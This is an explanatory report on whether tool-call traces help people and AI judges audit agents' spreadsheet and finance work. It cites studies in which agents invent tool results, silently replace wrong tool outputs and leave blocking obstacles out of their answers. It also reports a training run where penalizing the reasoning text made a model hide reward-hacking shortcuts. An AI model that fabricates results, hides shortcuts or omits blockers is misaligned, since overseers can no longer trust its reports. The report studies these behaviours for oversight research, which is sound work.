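Even with a perfect log, there would be almost a one-in-four chance that something else was wrong. The real odds would differ between links, and a well-built harness probably records calls far more reliably than a model chooses them.

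*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads a trace and separately scores the arguments, the tool's output and the answer's faithfulness to that output. If a tool returns a fare of $5,000 and the model reports $1,000, the faithfulness score drops but the tool's score doesn't. A very low faithfulness score also caps the overall score at 30 out of 100, so good scores elsewhere can't hide it. But the software needs the correct result to score the tool's output. That result is available in a simulated test environment, but a reviewer with a real workbook usually doesn't have it.

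### Checking traces by replay

Gurram's *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (April 2026, since revised) used replay to check traces on a large scale. It covers 13 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and several small open models, all much weaker than today's best. The agents used simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping.

Most of these tools always return the same result for the same request, so Gurram could work out the correct result for each task. A fixed program then checked four things in each trace:

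- whether the right tools ran
- whether they ran with the right arguments
- whether the agent made the right changes, such as booking the appointment that the user asked for
- whether the figures in the answer matched the correct results

Gurram replayed 10,396 recorded calls, and each one returned the recorded result, except that the dates in forecasts differed. Gurram could not check calendar results this way, because several sessions shared the calendar and a result could depend on what another agent had just booked. For those calls, Gurram had to accept the result in the log.

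A shared company workbook has the same problem. If a colleague edits it after the agent has finished, replaying a read may return a different figure. The reviewer needs a copy of the workbook as it was during the run. To replay a search in BRTR, they would also need the same search index and embedding model.

Running the agent again is no substitute for replay, because a second run may give a different answer without showing how the first run reached its answer. Even at temperature 0, the setting meant to minimize randomness, two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini received different grades about 15% of the time.

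### Answers with no tool call behind them

Some agents in Gurram's study reported results from tools that never ran. A model might write a request for the weather in Mumbai and then state a temperature in the same reply. The harness ended the run when it detected a final answer, so the request was never executed and the temperature was made up. In one part of the study, the nine proprietary models produced 469 traces in which no tool ran, and 462 of those traces contained a request and a final answer in the same reply.

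Here are the results for eight of the models:

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a made-up tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 99% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 10.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61% | 17% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 14.5% |
| Hermes 3 8B | 37% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% |

These rates are minimums, because Gurram's rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

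Made-up results can fool people who see no evidence from the tools. Three annotators graded a sample of runs against short task descriptions, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai". They disagreed with Gurram's program on 18 runs. In eight of these, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. When Gurram checked all 18 against the replayed results, the program was right on 16 and the other two were ambiguous.

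A reviewer with a trace can catch this error easily, because no call returned the figure. But the log has to record calls that ran, not just requests the model wrote. In the Mumbai example, a log of the model's text would contain a normal-looking weather request, even though the trace of executed calls would be empty.

How often this happens depends heavily on the harness. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of its runs in Gurram's harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in function-calling format. BRTR uses that kind of format, so this failure is probably much rarer there. The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause, since in a separate test with four OpenAI models, the agents made up results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

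### A valid call with the wrong argument

Gurram also tested what happens when a tool call runs normally but contains a wrong argument. After the model wrote its first call, the software replaced one argument with a wrong but valid value, for example by changing London to Manchester or moving a date by 180 days. The agent received the result of the altered call and carried on. Gurram compared each of these runs with an unaltered run of the same task by the same model.

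Across 1,085 pairs of runs from seven models, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% without the change to 74.5% with it. The effect was larger in the 376 pairs where the altered run made at least one call and all its calls were valid. The models solved 277 of these tasks without the change and failed 186 of those, or 67%, with it. Gurram selected these pairs partly by how the altered runs turned out, so the 67% isn't a clean estimate of the effect. Across all pairs, the models failed 286 of the 516 tasks they solved without the change, or 55%.

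An automatic check of the call's format can't catch this kind of error. A tool's schema, which defines the arguments it accepts, might require a city to be text, and both "Manchester" and "London" meet that requirement. Similarly, Inputs!B3 and Inputs!B4 are both valid cell references, even though only one contains the long-run growth rate.

Gurram tested a monitor that stopped an agent after repeated tool errors. It stopped 3.2% of the altered runs and 3.5% of unaltered runs of the same tasks, so it did not help against wrong arguments.

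The agents rarely recovered either. In 157 of the 286 failures, they never repeated the call with the right argument. In 152 of those 157, the model's original request was correct and the software changed it afterward. A log of the model's requests would have shown "London", although the tool had looked up Manchester. Gurram logged both versions, which a reviewer would need to find the discrepancy.

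When the model itself picks the wrong argument, both versions are wrong, so the reviewer has to compare the argument with the question. This is easy when the argument is a city name, but for a cell reference the reviewer has to open the workbook and read the label.

The experiment measures how well agents recover from a wrong argument, not how often they choose one. Today's models may recover more often than those tested. The harness also made the work harder than necessary by omitting the argument names. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on unaltered tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

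### When the model overrules the tool

A model can also get the right answer by ignoring a wrong tool result. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says*, Adeniji, Shilpika and Papka (2026) gave eight models school-level arithmetic problems and a calculator. Each calculator result had a 15% chance of being replaced by a plausible error, such as a number off by one or two. The researchers told the models to use the calculator but not that it could be wrong.

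In one run, the calculator returned 5 for 2 × 3. Claude Opus 4.8 used 6 in its next step, without repeating the calculation or mentioning the error, and got the problem right. The table shows how five of the models dealt with wrong results, leaving out cases where the researchers' software couldn't tell which value the model had used:

| Model | Used the wrong result | Replaced it silently | Replaced it after rerunning the calculation or noting a problem |
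|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 10% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9% | 57% | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 37% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11% | 36% | 53% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 2% | 10% | 88% |

The silent shares are approximate. The software looked for phrases that suggested the model had noticed the error, and it could have missed some, especially when a company didn't show the model's full reasoning.

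A reviewer who traced the 6 in Claude's answer back to the calculator would find a 5. The answer is right but the trace doesn't support it, whereas in the margin example the trace supported a wrong answer. Replacing the calculator's result without saying so also hides the broken tool, which may cause a wrong answer the next time a model trusts it.

The models behaved very differently when they couldn't work out the result themselves. Adeniji and colleagues gave five of them chemistry questions that required looking up the energies of molecules. When the lookup returned a wrong value, the models used it in 681 of 702 cases (97%). They repeated the lookup in two of 718 cases. If the first lookup was wrong, they got 2% to 4% of the questions right.

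They even used the same calculator's wrong results more often on the chemistry task, in 63% of cases compared with 11% on arithmetic, and never reran a calculation. The researchers caution that the size of the errors also differed between the tasks, so the comparison is better evidence of the direction of the change than of how large it was.

Looking up a figure in a workbook is more like the chemistry task. A model can detect the error in 2 × 3 = 5, but it has no independent source for a private company's 2025 revenue. If someone typed 135.0 instead of 153.0, an agent would probably use the wrong figure.

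A trace can also show that an agent repeated a call without showing why, which makes it hard to tell whether the agent was checking its work. Adeniji and colleagues' software counted any repeated calculation as a check, so it gave credit to models that were stuck in a loop. People did little better. When two annotators judged which traces contained a real check, their agreement was only 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

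### What a reviewer has to judge

Replaying a tool call can't reveal a mistake in the workbook, because the call returns the same wrong figure every time. The reviewer has to compare the figure with a source outside the workbook, such as an invoice or a bank statement, or know the business well enough to find it implausible.

The trace also can't establish that the agent looked at enough evidence. A list of unopened sheets helps a reviewer only if the sheet names are informative. In the revenue example, a reviewer would know to check an unopened sheet called Restatements, but might miss the correction if it were on a sheet called Notes 2.

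The reviewer may have to ask the person who wrote the question whether the agent understood it. The answer to "How much did revenue grow?" could include or exclude a newly bought company, and the trace can be flawless either way. Benchmark solutions can also answer the wrong question. Gurram found that the stored solution contradicted the question in 360 of 945 tasks, for example by using a different product or date. Grading the agents against those solutions would have cut their average accuracy from 46.8% to 27.5%.

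### The gaps in BRTR's trace

Several things can influence BRTR's answer without appearing in its trace of calls and results.

BRTR passes a summary from one sub-task to the next, based on the model's closing response, but the trace doesn't include that response. Suppose one executor finds that a subsidiary's sales were $12.4 million, but the model writes $14.2 million in its response. The Excel executor then enters 14.2 in the group workbook. The trace contains the search result and the edit, so a careful reviewer could spot that the figures differ, but couldn't see the response where the model swapped the digits.

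Some errors in these summaries would be harder to see. If the source labels the $12.4 million as a forecast and the summary omits that label, the figures in the trace would still match, but the group workbook would present a forecast as actual sales.

The model can also make an error when it combines the summaries into the final answer. No tool call follows this step, so the error appears only in the answer. The reviewer has to compare each figure in the answer with the original results, even if every call in the trace looks right.

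The trace may also lack some of the evidence the model saw. Gulati and colleagues' algorithm leaves out the planner's opening search and has no step that adds the ten chunks the model starts with. Unless the software saves those chunks some other way, a figure taken from one of them would look made up.

The trace entries in the published algorithm also lack labels showing which sub-task they belong to. Several sub-tasks can run at once, so their calls may be mixed together in the trace. The working software may well record more than the published algorithm does.

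BRTR deletes old images from the conversation, and the paper doesn't state whether the stored trace keeps them. If the trace doesn't, a reviewer would have to open the original workbook to see the images the model received.

With the best models, BRTR got only two of 159 questions wrong on FRTR-Bench, both because it misread text in an image. Even a trace that kept the image would show only what the tool returned, not how the model read it.

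Saving the starting chunks, the summaries and the images would close most of these gaps. Until then, "full auditability" is too strong a description, because the trace omits some of what the model read and wrote.

### Why written reasoning is weaker evidence

The model's written reasoning can offer an explanation for why the agent chose a cell or skipped a sheet, but it may not reliably fill these gaps. The model writes that text, and training can change what it writes without improving what it does.

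Google came across an example in a small training run that wasn't part of any released model. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts were forms of reward hacking, which means getting a good grade without doing the task properly. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives the results:

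- Words related to shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. In a comparable run where the training process couldn't see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI has a related problem with GPT-6 Astra. It considers the model's reasoning harder to monitor than that of the model's predecessor, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*.

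A tool-call trace is harder to distort in this way because the harness writes it. If an agent types the expected result into a cell instead of calculating it, the trace includes the edit even if the model doesn't mention it.

Training could still make traces less informative. If a company rewarded agents for traces that looked thorough, the agents might learn to add cross-checks that could never find an error. The calls would be real, but they would give a reviewer no more reason to trust the work.

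### Obstacles that the answer leaves out

A log is especially useful when something went wrong and the agent didn't mention it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention something that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) calls this "Blocker Deception". Extra instructions in Codex made the omissions much less common.

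Suppose an agent has to add up sales from four regional workbooks, but the one for the West region is missing. It adds up the other three and presents the result as total sales. Nothing in the answer looks wrong. The trace, however, contains a failed attempt to open the West file. A reviewer could find it in seconds by searching for error messages, then check whether the answer mentions each error. But if the agent never tried to open the file, the trace contains no error, and the reviewer would have to notice that a region was missing.

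A log can also show that a failure came from the server rather than the model. In Adeniji and colleagues' chemistry task, the server often failed to recognize tool calls by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and returned them as plain text. On questions with no planted errors, the model scored 52% when those runs were counted as wrong, but 97% on the runs that the server handled correctly. A team that saw only the answers might have replaced the model instead of fixing the server.

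### The case for keeping a trace anyway

People who favor traces can reply that traces are still worth having despite these gaps, because an untraceable answer can't be checked at all. Gurram's results support the practical side of this argument. The program accepted 49.4% of 1,040 runs when it could check only the final answers, and 41.5% when it had the full traces. In the experiment with wrong arguments, the error rate measured by three LLM judges that compared answers with task descriptions rose by only 2.5 percentage points, while the rate measured by the trace-based program rose by 22 points.

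Even without a trace, a reviewer who has the workbook can calculate the revenue growth independently and read the agent's formula, if it left one. But recalculating may take as long as doing the job without an agent, and it doesn't explain why the reviewer's answer differs from the agent's. If the reviewer gets 12.5% and the agent got 8.0%, the trace can show that the agent read the original 2024 revenue and never opened the sheet that restated it.

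## Do traces help reviewers catch more errors?

Traces have helped AI models catch errors that researchers planted in other agents' work. There is little evidence on whether they help people. One study of eight reviewers found a large benefit, but the reviewers who had the trace also had an AI assistant. No published experiment appears to have tested whether accountants or finance staff catch more spreadsheet errors when they have an agent's trace.

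### AI reviewers with and without the steps

An LLM judge often sees only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested what such a judge misses in a simulated customer-support desk that handles refunds. A fixed script first did each job correctly. It identified the customer, looked up the order, read the refund policy and checked whether the customer qualified. Then it paid the refund or passed the case on, and replied. Mohammadi made faulty copies of these runs by changing one step in each.

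Qwen2.5 14B judged every run twice, once from the request and reply and once from all the steps. The steps included the agent's short written thoughts as well as its tool calls and their results.

| What was wrong | Runs | Flagged from the reply | Flagged from the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool, made-up product code, skipped check or wrong refund, with the reply unchanged | 200 | 109 | 200 |
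| Agent stopped too early | 50 | 50 | 48 |
| Agent added a made-up promise to the reply | 50 | 25 | 9 |
| Nothing | 100 | 33 | 0 |

The 109 flags in the first row are only guesses. The reply is word for word the same as in the correct run, so the judge could not tell them apart and flagged both equally often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of correct originals that a judge flags from the share of faulty copies it flags. By this measure, the judge scored 16 percentage points when given the reply and 83 when given the steps.

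Showing the judge the steps did not help it catch made-up promises. In one run, the agent told the customer it had also canceled a subscription, but no tool call had done so. The judge checked all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. It caught one of the four invented sentences every time, but the other three only once in 42 runs. An AI reviewer of spreadsheet work could similarly approve every tool call and miss a figure that the agent misreported in its answer.

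The false alarms matter because most runs in normal use may be correct. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are faulty. At the rates in the test, the judge that sees only the reply would flag about 31 faulty runs and 314 correct ones, so only 9% of its flags would be right. With the steps, it would flag about 43 faulty runs and no correct ones. But the test had only 100 correct runs, so the true false-alarm rate with the steps could still be 3.6%. At that rate, the judge would also flag about 34 correct runs, and only 55% of its flags would be right.

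A trace also helps only if its reader is capable and has the right instructions. When Mohammadi showed the judge all the steps but asked it only about the reply, its score on the faults in the first row fell from 100 points to 69. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, flagged 397 of the 400 runs even with all the steps.

The advantage of seeing the trace disappeared in a small test with natural mistakes. Qwen2.5 14B ran the support desk itself 60 times, and a rule-based program found faults in 13 runs, all of which had stopped too early. With only the reply, the judge flagged 11 of the 13 faulty runs and 18 of the other 47. With the steps, it flagged 6 and 4. The judge's flag rate was therefore 46 points higher for faulty runs than for the others with the reply, and 38 points higher with the steps. The test is too small to show that the reply works better, and the rules can't detect every fault,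 but the result suggests that tests with planted faults exaggerate the benefit of a trace.

### Checking a research report against its records

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI agent that does scientific research and saves its code, results and conversations as it works. A separate audit agent can search these records and answer questions about them.

The first test used 50 claims from the agent's report on classifying stars, 25 of which had been corrupted, for example by inflating a result or removing a caveat. GPT-5.6 Sol then labeled each claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was 0.965 with the records and 0.268 with only the report.

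The 0.268 doesn't necessarily mean that the model was bad at judging claims. If it had called all 50 claims misrepresented, it would have found every error and been right half the time:

F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.667

It probably scored lower because it seldom called a claim misrepresented without evidence, which is sensible.

How the records were organized also mattered. AI auditors did worse with records from two other research agents. In one case, a report inflated a measure of data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors noticed. The summary they needed pointed to another file, which contained the true figure.

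All 25 errors were mismatches between the report and the records, the kind of error that is easiest to find with a trace. The same kind of check would have missed the wrong answer in the earlier margin example, because that answer matched its trace.

### People with an audit agent

Queen and colleagues then gave eight machine-learning researchers an hour each to find errors in an agent-written paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations. The paper contained 36 planted errors, chosen after the team had removed the easiest and those almost impossible to find in an hour.

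The team randomly split eight reviewers into two groups of four. The first group had the paper and the code, and was told not to use AI tools. The second group also had the saved records and an audit agent.

| Result | Paper and code | Records and audit agent as well |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Share of the 36 planted errors | 0.7% | 9.7% |
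| Reported problems that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

The four reviewers with the audit agent found 14 planted errors, and the four without it found one. That 14-fold ratio is very uncertain, because it would have fallen to seven if the group without the agent had found one more error. Even if every reviewer with the agent had found more errors than every reviewer without it, random assignment alone would produce that result one time in 70.

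A bigger problem is that one group had both the records and an AI assistant, while the other had neither. The assistant could have helped by searching the code faster, even without the records. To measure the effect of the records, the study would have needed a group with an AI assistant that could read only the paper and the code.

The audit agent also made mistakes. In one session, it reported a numerical error, then withdrew the claim after the reviewer pointed to a figure in the paper. Even with its help, the average reviewer missed 90% of the planted errors. The reviewers were checking scientific research, so the rates could be very different for accounting.

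### How well people inspect spreadsheets without a trace

In Panko's 1999 study, *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. They then met in groups of three, which found 83%.

The groups never discovered a new error. They only pooled what their members had already found, and one group even lost an error. If three people each had a 63% chance of finding any given error, independently of each other, at least one of them would find it 95% of the time:

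1 − 0.37³ ≈ 0.95

The groups did worse than this because people tend to miss the same errors. *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (2008) combined the work of every possible trio of students and got a similar result. On average, a trio would have corrected 81% of the errors.

Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) used 97 errors that students had made by accident while building a financial forecast. The paper also describes an experiment by Warren Anderson with 65 fairly experienced spreadsheet users. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) describes another experiment, by Dennis Galletta and colleagues, whose participants included certified accountants.

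| Experiment | Errors | Reviewers | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson, 2004 | 15 planted | Experienced users, alone | 37% |
| Galletta and colleagues, 1993 | Planted | Accountants and business students, alone | 56% |
| Aurigemma and Panko, 2010 | 97 natural | Students, alone | 56% |
| Panko, 1999 | 8 planted | Students, alone | 63% |
| Panko, 1999 | 8 planted | Students, in threes | 83% |

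The accountants did only slightly better than the business students, and people with spreadsheet experience did no better than those without it. A finance team therefore can't assume that an experienced reviewer will find most of an agent's errors.

Reviewers also catch some types of error more often than others. In Aurigemma and Panko's study, they found 69% of the errors in which someone had typed the wrong thing, but only 48% of those in which someone had planned the wrong calculation. A planning error can produce a formula that looks normal. Many agent errors are planning errors, such as using the wrong definition of debt, and a trace doesn't supply the right definition.

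Inspection is also slow. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008) reports that Panko's students needed about 45 minutes to inspect a spreadsheet with only about 20 different formulas. In Panko's own commercial work, three to five people spent an average of about 50 hours each on an inspection. A trace would be useful even if it only helped reviewers find the same errors faster, but having to read it as well as the workbook could slow them down.

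AI reviewers may beat these rates on a simple sheet without a trace. *Large Language Models for Spreadsheets* (2025) gave 20 models a small spreadsheet with 12 planted errors. The models found between four and all 12, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, now well out of date, did best. This is another reason to separate the effect of a trace from the effect of an AI assistant.

### People checking an agent's work

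People who build spreadsheets with an AI agent may inspect them less carefully than the students in these experiments did. In the user study for *TableTalk* (2025), participants did very little testing, whether they used the TableTalk agent or the comparison tool. Other people then evaluated the finished spreadsheets and found formula errors in those made with each tool.

Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people should take part in decisions while the agent is working, and that better tools for reviewing the result are not enough. Their 16 participants used both PISTA, the agent that pauses after important steps, and a standard agent of equal ability. The researchers report that PISTA's users caught errors they would have missed in a review of the finished work. The conclusion may be right, but the study didn't test whether a log helps someone who reviews the workbook later, as a manager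 or auditor usually does.

The most direct evidence on people reading traces comes from web tasks. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. Participants used Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its steps and screenshots.

One task in the first study was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price of a youth ticket and estimated it. The trace was on the screen, but only three participants noticed the estimate, and none of those three got the right answer.

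In the third study, the researchers added a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions to the display, with links to the relevant steps. Participants judged 77.1% of the answers correctly with the new display and 72.9% with the old one. Each figure covers 48 judgments, so the difference is only two. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer were a little faster with the new display, taking 230 seconds instead of 271.

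Both displays included the full trace, so the study can't show how people would have done without one. In *From Watching to Steering* (2026), 20 people answered questions about ten coding-agent traces. They understood the traces and located errors better with a visual display than with the agent's ordinary log, but this study didn't test people without a trace either.

### Why a tidy log can raise trust

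Automation bias is the tendency to accept what a machine produces without checking it enough. Panko describes an experiment in which students who used a grammar checker made more grammatical errors than those who wrote without one, because they often accepted its wrong suggestions.

A trace could have a similar effect. People tend to accept an AI system's output when checking it seems more effort than it is worth, according to earlier research that Sabouri and colleagues discuss. A log with dozens of calls takes a lot of effort to check. It also looks like careful work, so a reviewer may skim it, see a sensible sequence of steps, and feel that they have checked the answer.

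Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of a trace in their second study. Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. Participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the flowchart may not have caused the whole difference.

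The third study found a similar problem with the improved display. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the improved display and 3.6 with the old one. The estimate is imprecise, so the true difference could be close to zero. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements contributed to the higher confidence, since some were wrong.

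Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere. In the margin example, a reviewer could confirm every search and calculation and end up more confident in a wrong answer than if they had never seen the trace.

Experts may miss errors in AI output even when checking it is their only task. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They caught large errors more often, but only 55% of the largest.

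### The experiment that would settle it

The BRTR paper reports no test of reviewers using its traces. In Gulati and colleagues' tests, evaluators compared BRTR's answers with reference annotations, which measures how often the answers were right but not whether someone with a trace would notice the wrong ones.

An experiment could test this by giving finance professionals the same agent-made workbooks under four conditions:

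| | Without the trace | With the trace |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | Answer and workbook | Answer, workbook and trace |
| AI assistant | Assistant can read the answer and workbook | Assistant can also read the trace |

Comparing the columns would show the effect of the trace, and comparing the rows would show the effect of the assistant. All reviewers should have the same amount of time, because extra time alone could help them catch more errors.

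Each faulty workbook should have a correct version, as in Mohammadi's test, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would appear to have found every error. No reviewer should see both versions or know how many workbooks are faulty. The errors should come from real agent runs, since planted errors may be easier to spot in a trace.

The researchers should record separately whether each reviewer noticed an error and whether they located it, as *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) does in its study design. They should also record each reviewer's time and confidence. To test for automation bias, they could give some reviewers a longer trace with extra cross-checks that are real but could never reveal the error. If the longer trace raised confidence but not detection, it would be creating false trust.

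The experiment would have to be much larger than the existing ones. Suppose reviewers find 56% of errors without a trace, as in Aurigemma and Panko's study, and a trace raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, each condition would need about this many reviews of workbooks with one error each:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.56 × 0.44 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.14² ≈ 183

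If each person reviewed four faulty workbooks, that would take about 46 people per condition, or 184 in total. The real number would be higher because a careful reviewer tends to be careful every time, so four reviews by one person provide less information than four by different people.

The results should also be reported separately for each kind of error. A trace would probably help most when it contains the only sign of a mistake, as when an agent reads just 1,000 rows of a longer list, and least when the workbook itself contains a wrong figure. Averaging the two could make traces look moderately useful for every kind of error.

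## How have finance experts graded agents' spreadsheets?

Finance experts have generally graded AI-made workbooks below professional standard, though sometimes only slightly. In the most direct comparison, financial models built by professionals averaged 77.2% on a detailed rubric, while those built by the better of two agents averaged 70.9%. But experts often disagree about what makes a workbook good, and many published scores come from an LLM judge, with experts checking only a sample.

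### What experts look for

A rubric is a list of criteria with rules for scoring each one. Yen and colleagues grade MBABench workbooks on accuracy, formulas and format. Here are some of the ways a workbook can fail:

| Group | Criterion | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Task completed | The task asked for a scenario analysis, and the workbook has none |
| Formula | Ranges | A sales total covers three salespeople and ignores a fourth whom someone adds later |
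| Formula | Absolute references | A formula finds the exchange rate in the first row but points to the wrong cell when someone copies it down |
| Formula | Readable logic | One very long formula does a calculation that needs several labeled steps |
| Format | Readability | The dates at the top disappear when the user scrolls down |

The sales total is still right when the agent finishes the workbook, so comparing it with a reference solution wouldn't reveal the problem. But an expert who reads the formula can see that the total will later be wrong.

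Krumdick and colleagues use a longer rubric, with up to 140 criteria, and deduct more points for mistakes that would take a person longer to fix. A workbook that uses the wrong company filing or fiscal year automatically scores zero.

Both groups had to weight the criteria, and Yen and colleagues acknowledge that any weighting is subjective. A firm that cares more about formulas than borders could get a different ranking from the same verdicts.

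### How well an LLM judge matches the experts

Krumdick and colleagues' graders needed more than two and a half hours per task. At that pace, grading one agent on 206 MBABench tasks would take over 500 hours. Yen and colleagues therefore use an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running the judge once on every agent's work costs about $1,700.

Two MBAs and three finance professionals spent more than 700 hours on writing the criteria and testing the judge. For the main test, experts graded 24 workbooks from Claude's web version, Claude for Excel and ChatGPT for Excel on 17 criteria each, which makes 408 verdicts. The judge had an accuracy of 0.92, a balanced accuracy of 0.88 and an F1 score of 0.85. These counts fit all three measures:

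| | Experts found a fault | Experts found no fault |
|---|---|---|
| Judge flagged a fault | 96 | 10 |
| Judge found no fault | 24 | 278 |

Accuracy is the share of verdicts on which the judge and the experts agree:

(96 + 278) / 408 = 0.92

This agreement rate overstates how well the judge finds faults, because most verdicts involve no fault. A judge that passed everything would agree with the experts 71% of the time.

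Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, so the rarer faults count as much as the passes:

Faults caught: 96 / 120 = 0.800

Sound criteria passed: 278 / 288 = 0.965

Balanced accuracy: (0.800 + 0.965) / 2 = 0.88

The judge that passed everything would score only 0.5.

For F1, the share of the judge's flags that are right is 96 / 106, or 0.906:

2 × 0.906 × 0.800 / (0.906 + 0.800) = 0.85

By these counts, the judge missed an average of one fault per workbook. This has little effect on a ranking if the judge misses about as many for every agent, but it matters to someone deciding whether to send a particular workbook to a client.

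The judge matched the experts more closely on accuracy than on format. Of their 34 disagreements, 24 were about format, mostly readability and borders, and four were about accuracy.

Yen and colleagues also report results for two versions of the judge, one that reads the whole workbook in a single prompt and one that uses tools to search workbooks too big for a single prompt. The single-prompt version had higher accuracy (0.94 against 0.90) but lower balanced accuracy (0.83 against 0.89). Its scores imply that it missed about a third of the faults. The two versions graded different workbooks, so the comparison doesn't prove that tools help, but it does show that a judge can have high accuracy and still miss many faults.

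In a separate test, the judge caught 50 of the 54 faults (93%) that the team had planted in reference solutions, compared with about 80% of the faults in agents' own work. Testing with planted faults probably overstates how well the judge catches faults, as with human reviewers and traces.

The paper doesn't report whether the experts knew which agent had built each workbook, or how often two experts gave the same verdict. Without that agreement rate, the 0.92 is hard to interpret. The judge is as good as another expert if two experts would agree only 92% of the time, but clearly worse if they would agree 99% of the time.

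### High agreement can still hide a bias

Krumdick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.986 between different graders' scores, and of 0.965 between those scores and a lead expert's. These are very high, but correlation is unaffected by any constant difference between graders. If one grader gives three workbooks 60, 70 and 80 points and another gives them 50, 60 and 70, the correlation is 1, even though the second grader is always 10 points stricter.

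Giving the LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the detailed rubric raised its correlation with human grades from 0.20 to 0.63, but it still consistently gave agents higher scores than people did. It also seemed to favor its own work, so the researchers left Sonnet 4.6 out of one comparison between agents.

For charts, *SpreadsheetBench 2* reports the simplest measure of agreement, the share of AI judges' verdicts that match human ones. People with finance experience checked 806 verdicts on Claude Opus 4.6's charts, and a majority vote of three AI judges agreed with them 94.5% of the time. The benchmark's main scores come from only one of those judges, GLM-4.6V, which agreed with them 90.9% of the time.

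Many of the criteria are very specific, such as whether an axis starts at $15, which makes agreement easier. Even two graders who each passed two thirds of the criteria at random would agree 56% of the time. The 94.5% agreement is far above that, but the check covered only the model with the best charts. The judges differed more on the weakest model, MiniMax M2.5, which scored 17% with one judge and 29% with another.

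### Which workbook do people prefer?

People can also compare two workbooks and pick the better one, without a rubric. *SpreadsheetArena* (Kundurthy, Na and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,357 votes comparing workbooks from 16 models. A user types a request and sees four pairs of workbooks without the models' names. For each pair, the user can prefer one, call them equally good, or reject both. Users preferred one workbook in 87.5% of the votes.

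These models each wrote a whole workbook in one go, without tools, so they are not agents in the sense used here. The votes date from January 2026 or earlier, so the ranking is out of date, but the method is still useful to understand.

The researchers turn the votes into ratings like those of chess players, in which only the difference between two ratings matters. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is:

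1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Claude Opus 4.5 came first with a rating of 1550, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 1427. The 123-point gap means that people would prefer the Opus workbook about 67% of the time. The ratings don't show whether either workbook is good enough to use.

Appearance seems to influence the votes. Kundurthy and colleagues measured 29 features of each workbook and found that those with more text and more colored cells tended to win. Workbooks with many formula errors tended to lose, while lookup and conditional formulas had no clear link to winning. When the researchers adjusted for all 29 features, Claude Opus 4.5 stayed first but lost 217 points. These findings are correlations, so they don't show that adding color to a particular workbook would make it win.

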